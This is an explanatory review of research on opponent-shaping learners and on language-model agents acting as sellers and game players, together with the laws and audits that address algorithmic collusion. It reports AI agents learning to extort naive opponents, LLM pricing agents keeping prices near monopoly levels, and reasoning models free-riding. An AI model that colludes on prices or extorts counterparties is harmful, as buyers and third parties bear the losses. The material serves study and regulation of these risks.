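LOLA assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, show how this can hurt both. In their example, two riders sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite ways. They choose how hard to pedal, x and y, and try to minimise these losses:

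first rider: (x + y)² − 2x

second rider: (x + y)² − 2y

Two riders on a tandem want their efforts, x and y, to cancel out, but each would rather pedal forward. When x + y = 1, neither can reduce its loss by changing its effort alone, and their average loss is zero. Naive learners that reach such a fixed point stay there. LOLA agents leave it because each pedals harder on the assumption that the other will give way, which Letcher and his co-authors call "arrogant" behaviour. At a learning rate of 0.1, LOLA agents can settle only where x + y = 4/3, and their average loss there is 4/9.

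They first tried dropping the steering term while still letting each agent respond to the other's predicted step. This preserved the fixed points, but the agents mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma. So to cooperate here, an agent has to consider how it can change what its opponent learns, as well as predict it. Their final method, Stable Opponent Shaping, keeps the steering term but weakens it near fixed points and where it conflicts too strongly with the stable direction. This method also preserved the fixed points, and its agents played tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA's.

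*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) tested whether LOLA's false assumption about its opponent was the cause. An agent can instead assume that its opponent is a LOLA agent, then that the opponent expects to face a LOLA agent, and so on, but these levels of reasoning need not converge. In the tandem game with a learning rate of 1, starting from x = y = 0, the first three levels give steps of 2, 6 and 14, and the steps keep growing.

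Willi and colleagues instead trained neural networks to find update rules under which each agent's assumption about the other is correct. They proved that even these rules can fail to preserve the fixed points, so the false assumption can't fully explain that failure.

Their experiments also show that, to cooperate, agents need to expect each other to learn fast enough. When the agents assumed a learning rate of 0.03 for their opponents, every method tested ended in mutual defection. When they assumed a rate of 1, agents using the new method learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat and earned close to the best joint payoff. The pool example shows why low rates lead to defection. If η is too small, an agent gains less from teaching its opponent than it loses by returning the opponent's favours.

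### How two extortioners come to cooperate

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why two agents that anticipate learning can cooperate, even though such agents tend to extort. Agents trained against naive learners learned to extort them. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative. Extortion makes it profitable for the other agent to cooperate more, and now each agent faced that incentive.

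This also explains why LOLA stops cooperating if it looks too far ahead. With few look-ahead steps, its simulated opponent stays close to the real one, which is also trying to extort. With many steps, the simulated opponent has time to learn to give in, so both agents try to extort each other and earn little. Looking further ahead made these agents better at exploiting naive learners but worse at cooperating with each other.

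Cooperation also depended on having some less sophisticated agents in the group. Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents came to cooperate, even when they started with unconditional defection, but groups made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. A naive learner changes its strategy from one game to the next, so a learning-aware agent can see the effect of its own behaviour. It can't see this in another learning-aware agent, which updates much less often.

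Meulemans and colleagues' learning rule doesn't need the opponent's parameters, because the agent watches the opponent learn over many games. They also tested it in a game where two agents harvest apples, which grow faster when the agents clean a river. Learning-aware agents divided the cleaning more evenly than agents trained with earlier methods. When paired with a naive learner, they left more of the cleaning to it, but the naive learner still earned more than it did against agents trained with the earlier methods.

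Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler way to shape opponents and proved that existing methods already use it implicitly. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the agent would normally do in that situation. As *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the rule, with two agents an agent scores each action by

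own advantage + βγ × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × other agent's advantage

where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. If the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, the sum is positive and the agent favours actions that help the other. If it has gone badly, the agent favours actions that hurt the other. The rule thus builds in reciprocity.

### Working out the opponent during a game

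More recent agents can learn about an opponent within a single game. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against random fixed strategies. The networks weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer it from the moves so far.

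The networks learned to identify a fixed strategy and adapt to it within the game. This made them open to extortion, much like a naive learner. Through slower training across games, they then learned to exploit the same weakness in others. Because each network in a pair was both an extortioner and a possible victim, the two ended up cooperating.

Cooperation collapsed when the researchers removed the fixed opponents, and when they told each network what kind of opponent it was facing. In the second case, the networks had better information but no longer needed to adapt during the game, so other agents had less opportunity to shape their behavior. With one of the two training methods, some pairs of extortioners began to cooperate but then returned to defection.

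The newest result, from November 2026, is DUOS, a learning rule that a computer discovered by trial and error (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*). When in use, it sees only its own payoffs and both agents' moves. By the end of 50 matches against a naive learner, DUOS was cooperating in only 16 percent of rounds, while the naive learner was cooperating in 93 percent. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS playing its final strategy unchanged from the start, the naive learner cooperated in just 14 percent of rounds. Its cooperation therefore came from how DUOS changed its behaviour over time, not from DUOS's final strategy alone. Two copies of DUOS playing each other cooperated in 99.8 percent of their final rounds.

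Lee and colleagues also compared how well other learners did against copies of themselves. In the table, 1 is the best average payoff among the learners in the tournament and 0 is the worst. Shaper, a method from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), was designed for longer, more complex games. In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other. Each earns most by going straight while the other swerves, but both do worst if neither swerves.

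| Learner | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| LOLA, inferring the opponent's strategy | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| M-FOS | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Shaper | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| DUOS | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Copies of M-FOS did no better than naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma and much worse in Chicken. Lee and colleagues suspect that M-FOS and Shaper learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against naive learners. A version of M-FOS that had also trained against other M-FOS learners scored slightly above DUOS in the prisoner's dilemma. The ability to shape opponents therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation, because agents also need experience with others that can do the same.

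Learners don't always need to anticipate how their opponents learn in order to cooperate. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), isolated pairs of ordinary gradient learners ended in mutual defection, but such learners could cooperate when they belonged to a population and their learning rates varied.

### Who pays for the cooperation

With suitable training partners, anticipating how opponents learn makes mutual cooperation more likely, which the researchers count as success. Foerster and colleagues warn that failing to develop learning algorithms that lead to reciprocity "would lead to disastrous outcomes". Because their games include only the players, an outcome that is better for both players is better for everyone.

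When sellers learn to cooperate, buyers can lose more than the sellers gain. In the two-price table, each seller sells 6 units when both charge 4 and 5 units when both charge 5. Moving to the higher price gains the sellers 4 in total. The buyers pay 1 more for each of the 10 units they still buy, and lose another 1 in total by giving up two units that were worth more to them than the old price. Their total loss is 11, almost three times the sellers' gain. Dorner likewise says that collusion in general does more than move money from buyers to sellers, because firms also supply less.

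Extortion can also lead to collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018) describes an algorithm that sets quantities so that a human rival who maximises their own profit ends up colluding, while the algorithm takes the larger share of the profit. In laboratory experiments against people, collusion rose and social welfare fell steadily.

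## Language models as sellers and as players of social dilemmas

All the sellers and players described so far began with no knowledge of markets and learned from their own results. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, already contains a good deal of information about price wars and cartels, so it can set sensible prices from the first round.

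A language model adapts through the text it receives, while the model itself doesn't change during the game. Each round, a program sends it instructions, the recent prices and profits, and usually notes that it wrote the round before. The model answers with a price and new notes. It has no table of estimates and therefore no learning rate.

A language model seller has no exploration rate. It does have a temperature, but this sets how randomly the model chooses words, and varied wording need not produce varied prices. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) recorded the opening prices of 220 sellers that used the same Gemini model at a temperature of 1, and all of them opened at exactly 3.00. Exploration thresholds and convergence theorems therefore don't carry over directly, and researchers have to study such sellers by experiment. In these experiments, a more sophisticated seller can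 be a larger model, a newer one, or one trained to reason at length before it answers. Models also differ by family, meaning the developer and training behind them.

### A few words in the instructions

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tests language models as sellers in the standard logit duopoly. In the current version, from August 2026, each run lasts 300 rounds. The sellers see up to 100 past rounds and their own notes, but not the demand formula, and nothing in their instructions suggests collusion.

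The economists first tested five models as monopolists. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price, in all three of its runs, so they used it for the main experiment. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the economists deleted them after every round.

They then wrote two prompts for the duopoly and ran each 21 times. In both, they told the seller to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore many strategies. In Prompt 1, they also told it to do nothing that undermines profitability. In Prompt 2, they allowed risky experiments and noted that a seller with a lower price than its competitor typically sells more.

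Prices ended above the competitive level of 1.47 under both prompts. Under prompt 2 they averaged 1.69, with a profit gain of about 0.55. Under prompt 1 they were clearly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Prompt 1 sellers already had the information in prompt 2. When the economists asked them whether pricing below the competitor typically sells more, they answered yes all 20 times.

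Wording mattered even more in a repeated auction where two bidders valued the item equally and the winner paid its own bid. Bidders whose prompt stressed that lower bids mean lower payments earned 11.5 percent of the item's value on average. Those whose prompt stressed that higher bids win more often earned 0.6 percent, which is almost full competition.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the pricing experiment with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, again with 21 runs per prompt. Prompt 1 again led to higher prices than prompt 2, but the whole range of prices was lower than in the earlier experiment. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs under prompt 1 and 29 percent under prompt 2.

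In February 2026, Fish and colleagues also ran prompt 1 with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. The average price over 21 runs was 1.79 and the median was 1.72, so a far more capable model still priced well above the competitive level. But its average profit gain was only about 0.43. Two sellers that both charged 1.79 would have a profit gain of 0.89, so prices must have varied widely between runs or between the two sellers. GPT-4 had come closer to monopoly profits with the same prompt. The newer model also had a newer kind of memory, so the comparison doesn't show whether its better reasoning caused the difference.

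### Price wars in the notes and in the prices

Since these sellers write down their plans, researchers can edit a plan and see how the price changes. Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of their GPT-4 runs and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. In 3,024 such tests, the next price rose by 0.039 on average. In 4,032 tests that used sentences about undercutting instead, it fell by 0.038. Both interventions also erased the seller's other notes, but that can't explain why the price moved in opposite directions.

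The plans therefore influence prices, and avoiding price wars is one reason the agents set high prices, though probably not the main one. The effect of the inserted sentence is less than a tenth of the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans mention a price war.

To find out whether sellers punish price cuts, the economists measured how each seller's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous round. Under prompt 1, a seller lowered its price by about 0.10 (standard error 0.05) for every 1.00 its rival had cut. About half of a seller's own price change also carried over to the next round, so its full response to a lasting cut builds up to about a fifth of the cut. Under prompt 2, the immediate response was only 0.02 for every 1.00.

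They interpret this as a reward-punishment pattern, but the response is too small to deter a price cut. Suppose both sellers charge 1.90 and earn 0.337 per round. If one permanently cuts its price to 1.65, the other eventually lowers its own by a fifth as much, to 1.85. The first seller then earns about 0.383 per round.

A large price cut might provoke a stronger reaction than the ordinary price movements in the data, and forcing a seller to make one would test this. Without that test, these sellers may be holding back from undercutting to avoid a price war that their rivals would never start. That would be seeming collusion under the definition used so far.

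### Size, patience and the number of sellers

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used a smaller open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason before answering. They ran each condition ten times in the same logit market. A run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

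| Two sellers | Average price (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 (0.03) |
| Both impatient | 1.47 (0.01) |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 (0.02) |
| One cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 (0.01) |
| Patient 32-billion and 14-billion models | 1.78 (0.01) |
| Language model and trained Q-learner, no longer learning | 1.51 (0.02) |
| Language model and trained Q-learner, still learning | 1.58 (0.04) |

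The sellers' patience here is set only by a line in their instructions, which gives them a discount factor of 0.95 or 0. With a factor of 0, they charged almost exactly the competitive price. The instruction has to be this explicit to work. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 sellers only that earlier profit is preferable to later profit, the average price stayed at 1.69, and the sellers mentioned price wars in their plans more often than before.

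Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience make collusion fragile. But when one seller was patient and the other impatient, the price was 1.62, close to 1.64, the midpoint between the prices of the patient and impatient pairs. One impatient seller lowers the price about half as much as two do, so the mismatch itself seems to have little additional effect.

The pairs with a Q-learner never settled. Keppo and his co-authors attribute this to the Q-learner's inability to interpret the language model's signals, but there are simpler explanations. Trained Q-learners in the 2020 experiment also lost most of their coordination when they met a new partner. And under the exploration schedule Keppo and his co-authors report, a Q-learner makes only about 250 random picks, compared with 250,000 in the setting Calvano and his co-authors studied most closely.

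Pairing a large model with a smaller one made little difference to prices. The mixed pair charged 0.026 less than two large models, a small gap but probably not due to chance, and took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. In one run that the researchers examined closely, the larger model held a steady price early on while the smaller one experimented and then followed. Later the larger model moved to 1.75, just below its rival's 1.80, and took more of the market. The study shows that a size gap doesn't prevent high prices. It doesn't report any market with two small models, so it doesn't show whether larger models collude more than smaller ones.

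The researchers also varied the number of sellers, but they compared every price with 1.47, which is the competitive price only when there are two sellers. The next table instead uses the benchmarks that the demand formula gives for each number of sellers.

| Patient sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
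| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 (lowest price, never settled) |

Three sellers thus reached the full monopoly price, perhaps partly because it was a round number. Four sellers charged 23 percent more than the competitive price and five charged 15 percent more, whereas the study reports 11 and 3 percent. Prices did fall as sellers were added beyond three, but they stayed further above the competitive level than the published percentages suggest.

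In a check with five runs per condition, GPT-5-mini, which Keppo and his co-authors describe as more capable, set more extreme prices. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, so far above the monopoly price that their profit gain was only about 0.14. Two impatient sellers charged 1.05, barely above cost, although either could have more than tripled its profit by raising its own price to about 1.33. Adding a single sentence telling the patient sellers to avoid collusion lowered their price from 2.31 to 1.04, a far larger change than any difference in model size produced.

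### Four model families in one market

Lee put four sellers in a logit market and varied which models they used. All the models were their developers' cheapest versions, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Lee tested 11 combinations, running each one 20 times for 200 rounds. The competitive price with four sellers is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Sellers | Profit gain (95% interval) | Average price | Runs that settled |
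|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.88) | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 (0.54 to 0.87) | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.45) | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 (−0.45 to 0.17) | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 (0.85 to 0.96) | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 (0.59 to 0.85) | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 (0.14 to 0.51) | 1.56 | 16 |
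| One of each | 0.02 (−0.29 to 0.28) | 1.41 | 5 |

The same instructions produced anything from near-competition to near-monopoly, depending on the model family. The GPT sellers charged the highest prices but earned the lowest profits. They moved a little toward their rivals' prices each round and usually drifted far above the monopoly price, where many customers stop buying. A regulator who looked only at their low profits would have mistaken this for competition.

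Much of the difference comes from the first few rounds. Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50. Both then lowered their prices for about 30 rounds, after which prices barely changed, whatever level they had reached. But in four of the 20 Gemini runs the price stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit. In their notes, the sellers described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

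Sellers that undercut these high prices faced little threat of retaliation. If three sellers charge the monopoly price and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, the fourth earns 0.34 instead of 0.20. Yet after round 30, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the round after a rival undercut them only 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers only 18 percent. Much of this high pricing is therefore probably seeming collusion, although the sellers often used words like "cooperate" and "coordinate" in their notes.

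Sellers that noticed the missed profit could undercut each other, as Abada and his co-authors would expect of better learners. But four sellers stuck at 3.00 could also all lower their prices to 2.05, which would help customers and earn the sellers full monopoly profits. Better reasoning could therefore lower prices while making collusion more successful.

Mixing model families didn't reduce collusion in general. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at high prices because Gemini's opening prices were high, but no two-family result remained significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. Only the market with one seller from each family was clearly less collusive than the average uniform market. According to Lee's summary, *Institutional AI*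 (2026) likewise found that pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs from the same developer in a quantity-setting duopoly.

In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini kept prices high, but each DeepSeek seller earned a higher profit by undercutting it. Gemini charged 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79, and Gemini rarely responded to the lower price.

### What the seller gets to see

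Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, kept the model fixed and changed how it was connected to the market. They mostly used Gemini 3 Flash in a market where the cheaper seller serves everyone, each unit costs the seller 0.10 and customers pay at most 0.36.

In one version, the model set a price every round after receiving the full list of recent prices, including its rival's. Two of these sellers kept prices high in five runs of 300 rounds, and customers got 15 percent of the total gains from trade. In another version, the model received a summary of its own results every 25 rounds and assigned a probability to each of 21 prices. A program then drew prices using those probabilities. In ten runs of 2,000 rounds, prices fell to near cost and customers got 95 percent of the gains.

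To find out which change mattered, the researchers altered the first version one step at a time in the logit duopoly, with five runs per step. Having the models choose probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the gap between actual and competitive prices, and so did replacing the raw history with a summary. With all the changes, prices were 13 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price.

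But hiding prices isn't a reliable remedy. In a single run that paired a seller that could see its rival's price with one that couldn't, the one that couldn't inferred from its own sales that high prices were working. It raised its price after its rival did and earned 71 percent of the profit in the last 100 rounds.

Language models also adapted much faster than most of the learning algorithms in earlier sections. Over 2,000 rounds, the version with summaries earned 71 to 72 percent of all profit against four such algorithms, including Exp3, UCB and PPO, by undercutting them while they were still exploring. When the learning algorithms played each other, those without full information took 100,000 to ten million rounds to reach competitive prices, if they reached them at all.

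The language model's advantage disappeared against algorithms that calculate what every other price would have earned. One of these algorithms kept its price just below the language model's high prices and took 71 percent of the profit over 300 rounds. A simple program with good information could therefore beat a model with far broader abilities.

### Reasoning and public goods

The pool game used throughout is a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pool. With four players and a pool that grows by a factor of 1.6 and is split equally, each dollar contributed returns 40 cents to every player. The contributor loses 60 cents, and the other three gain $1.20 between them. Players who contribute nothing still get a share, which economists call free-riding.

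Two studies from 2025 found that models trained to reason contribute less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* compared models such as GPT-4o with reasoning models such as o1 in six games, three about cooperation and three about punishing others. In repeated group games, groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), players could also join an institution whose members could punish free-riders. Traditional models almost never free-rode, while reasoning models did so much more often. The reasoning models also joined the institution less and ended up with lower payoffs. A lack of ways to punish others therefore doesn't fully explain their free-riding, because this game offered one and they used it less.

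The newest evidence is more mixed. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested the reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. They cooperated 91 percent of the time with generous partners and 18 percent with extortionist ones, with standard errors of 1 point. They also cooperated more with partners that had a good reputation, 62 percent of the time compared with 42 percent.

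These models returned generosity and mostly refused extortion, whereas the naive gradient learners of the last section gave in to it. The models' behavior was therefore not simply selfish, which counts against the idea that reasoning generally destroys cooperation. It doesn't show that reasoning increases cooperation, because the result depends on how the partner behaves. A group of such models might cooperate fully or not at all, depending on how its members begin.

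*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found cooperation rates ranging from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer explained more of this variation than a model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

GPT-5 Nano also powered Lee's GPT sellers, which charged the highest prices of any group. One could not have predicted those prices from the model's low cooperation rate in the dilemmas, and a model can charge high prices without being inclined to cooperate.

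Q-learners needed memory to punish defection, but *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that showing language models a longer history can make them less cooperative. The effect varied a lot by model and game. Without explicit reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B contributed to the public good almost every time at every history length tested, while in other cases cooperation collapsed in some runs but not in others. The study contrasts this instability with the more systematic retaliation of models that reasoned step by step.

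Language models can also fail to cooperate for reasons other than selfish calculation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studies situations where they fail to help even though they would lose nothing by helping. Unlike a free-rider, a player in these situations gains nothing by holding back, so self-interest doesn't explain the failure.

### Has anyone isolated capability?

No study here varies capability alone and measures the result well enough to settle the question. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ in training, size, reasoning and memory. GPT-4o and o1 differ in training as well as ability, as do Claude and DeepSeek. The statistical comparison across developers can separate these influences only to the extent that the available models differ in one respect and not in others.

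The comparison of models with 32 and 14 billion parameters is a better test of the effect of capability, because both models belong to one family and had the same instructions, but the experiment never paired two of the smaller models with each other. Luo and her co-authors compared two sizes of GPT-5. The larger, GPT-5-mini, came close to full collusion and the smaller mostly competed, which supports the idea that capability helps collusion. But in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, patient sellers run by GPT-5-mini set prices above the monopoly level and earned little as a result.

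The cleanest way to test the effect of reasoning is to switch it on and off within one model, as Bichler and colleagues did with GPT-5.6 Terra. Without reasoning, two sellers charged the maximum price of 0.36 in almost every round and split the profit equally. With medium reasoning, the market price was still close to the maximum, at 0.34 in the last 100 rounds, but one seller took 96 percent of the profit. However, they ran each setting only once, and the temperature may also have differed.

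In the public goods experiments of 2025, reasoning models cooperated less. In pricing, the results are mixed, so the effect of reasoning doesn't clearly reverse between the two kinds of game. Reasoning isn't enough to prevent high prices, since the two patient DeepSeek-R1 sellers had a profit gain of about 0.9. It isn't necessary for high prices either, since Lee's Claude sellers reached 0.79 without it.

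What the players know may explain part of this. The rules of a public goods game usually state the payoffs, so a model that reasons can work out in one step that contributing a dollar loses it 60 cents. A seller in the pricing experiments doesn't know the demand formula and would have to cut its price to find out whether that raises its profit. When Keppo and his co-authors gave their reasoning model the formula in a one-shot game, it set a price within 5 percent of the competitive one.

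The instructions matter too. Most of the sellers were told to maximise profit over a long or unknown period, which makes a future price war relevant. The DeepSeek-R1 sellers that were told to consider only the current round competed. Public goods games also often have more than two players, which makes it harder to respond to one player without hurting the rest. Business language may also have an effect, since "avoid a price war" is common advice to firms, while textbooks use public goods games to explain free-riding.

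Researchers could separate these causes with the two-price table introduced earlier. The same model would play the game described either as a choice of prices or as a choice of contributions, with the payoffs shown or hidden, for one round or many, and with reasoning on or off. If reasoning lowered cooperation only when the payoffs were shown, the difference would come from what the players know. If reasoning lowered cooperation only when the game was described as a choice of contributions, the difference would come from the description, and results from public goods games would be weak evidence of how a model sets prices.

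## Laws and risk assessments that measure danger by capability

Two prominent laws select AI systems for oversight based on the computing power used to train them, which is a rough measure of their capability.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, that pose "systemic risk". A model falls under these rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, unless its provider can show that it poses no such risk. The European Commission can also add models below this threshold, for example because many businesses use them. The Act's preamble says that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. The European Parliament's short guide to the law, *AI Act* (2025), similarly describes regulating these models "according to their capabilities". *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that since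 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of their global turnover.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. It places its strictest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The catastrophic risks it covers include help making weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks carried out by models without human oversight, and models that escape their developer's control.

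Most of the sellers described so far are far below these thresholds. The Q-learners in the 2020 pricing experiment needed fewer than a hundred operations per round, or less than a billion over several million rounds. The European threshold is at least ten million billion times higher, and it applies only to general-purpose models, which Q-learners are not. The AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not petrol or consumer goods.

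Small language models also stay below the thresholds. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 7 billion parameters would therefore need about 240 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, far more than developers normally use.

### Forecasts about more advanced algorithms

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes most current pricing and trading algorithms as "relatively unsophisticated". It predicts that the risk of collusion will grow because firms have large financial incentives to deploy "more advanced, adaptive AI systems".

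This forecast combines wider use with greater capability. Wider use could raise the risk even if the software didn't improve, because more sellers that learn would face each other. Whether better software adds to the risk depends on what improves. Memory lets a seller learn to punish undercutting, but a seller without memory tends to compete if it can calculate what other prices would have earned.

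Very simple learning algorithms can produce seeming collusion without a meeting of minds, but some competition officials have also treated collusion between such algorithms as a future problem. Dorner quotes remarks attributed to Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, that automated systems reaching a meeting of minds "is still science fiction" and that authorities should watch "how algorithms are developing". This view assumes that algorithms must become more advanced before they can collude.

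In a joint 2019 report, the French and German authorities questioned whether simulations were strong evidence about real markets, a concern that applies to simple and advanced algorithms alike. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission told firms that price fixing by algorithm is still price fixing, a position that also doesn't depend on how capable the algorithm is.

### Margins at German petrol stations

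The best-known field evidence is a 2020 working paper by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu on German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They found that adoption raised margins by 9 percent at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28 percent when both adopted the software and did not change when only one did.

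Stations without local competitors had no such increase. If the software had simply become better at estimating what drivers would pay, their margins should have risen too. The software therefore seems to have weakened competition.

The economists had no list of which stations used the algorithms, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as how often it changed its price and how quickly it responded to rivals. They also did not observe how sophisticated the algorithms were, so the study can't show whether more advanced software raised margins more.

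*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats the result as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude, but quick price reactions offer a simpler explanation. In the two-price table, a seller that undercuts from 5 to 4 gains 1 per round until its rival follows, and then earns 2 less per round than if both had stayed at 5. If the rival follows within minutes, undercutting gains the seller little. A program that matches the lowest local price could follow that quickly without learning anything. The gradual rise in margins fits learning better, though station owners may also have needed time to find the right settings.

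### Laws about agreements and data

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements to restrict competition, not high prices as such. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement, as "not in itself unlawful". Dorner cites Stephen Breyer, who later joined that court, as explaining that judges can't sensibly order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to respond.

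Recent cases and bills therefore focus on how firms share information. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) explains that the government argued landlords used the software to share confidential data, which could raise rents even if the software never learned anything. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) instead presents the case as one of pricing systems that learned to behave like a cartel.

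The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a bill Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' non-public data. California's AB 325, which became law in 2025, bars firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or from pressuring others to adopt the algorithm's prices. The law also makes it easier for plaintiffs to bring a case without direct evidence of a conspiracy.

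Neither measure depends on how capable the algorithm is, so using even a simple formula could violate them. But they probably wouldn't cover two separate Q-learners that use only public prices, since their owners share no secrets and have made no agreement.

Rules could also restrict the public data that algorithms use. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) supports this approach, finding that when sellers change prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on what information the algorithms use to set prices.

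### How a regret audit works

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose judging a seller by its prices and sales, regardless of the program it uses. Under their definition, a seller is not colluding if its prices are close to the best response to the market it faces. They measure this by swap regret, which they call calibrated regret and which is the amount the seller could have gained by replacing one price with another every time it was charged.

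Take the two-price market, where each unit costs 1 to make, and suppose the rival always charges 5. The seller under audit draws its price at random each round, 5 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1. The audit then has five steps:

1. The seller records the probabilities, the price it drew and the number of units it sold. In 1,000 rounds, it sells 5 units in each of about 900 rounds at price 5, and 7 units in each of about 100 rounds at price 4.
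2. The auditor estimates what the seller would have sold by charging the same price in every round. Since price 4 had a probability of 0.1, the auditor multiplies the 700 units sold at that price by ten. This gives 7,000 units, or 7 per round. The same method gives 5 per round for price 5.
3. The auditor assumes a cost and calculates the gain from replacing each price. At a cost of 1, replacing 5 with 4 raises profit from 20 to 21. The seller charges 5 in 90 percent of rounds, so its regret is 0.9 per round.
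4. The auditor repeats this for every cost that seems plausible and keeps the lowest regret.
5. The auditor adds a margin of error, which shrinks as data accumulate, and fails the seller if the total exceeds a fixed limit.

The random draws matter because they let the auditor compare both prices under the same conditions.

Suppose the limit is 0.4 and there are enough data to make the margin of error negligible. The result then depends on the highest cost that the auditor considers plausible:

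| Highest plausible cost | Gain from replacing 5 with 4 | Lowest regret per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | fail |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.54 | fail |
| 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.18 | pass |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | pass |

The auditor doesn't need to know why the seller charges 5. The seller may never have learned that undercutting is profitable, or it may have learned that undercutting brings retaliation. Its regret is the same in both cases, because the calculation takes the rival's actual prices as given. The auditor therefore doesn't have to settle the dispute over whether Q-learners truly punish each other. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes such outcomes as not competitive, whether or not one calls them collusive.

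In the 2024 version, sellers had to try every price with some probability. The 2025 version drops this requirement, but the auditor assumes that any price the seller never charged would have produced the highest sales the data allow. A seller that never tests lower prices will therefore probably fail the audit, even if it made an honest mistake.

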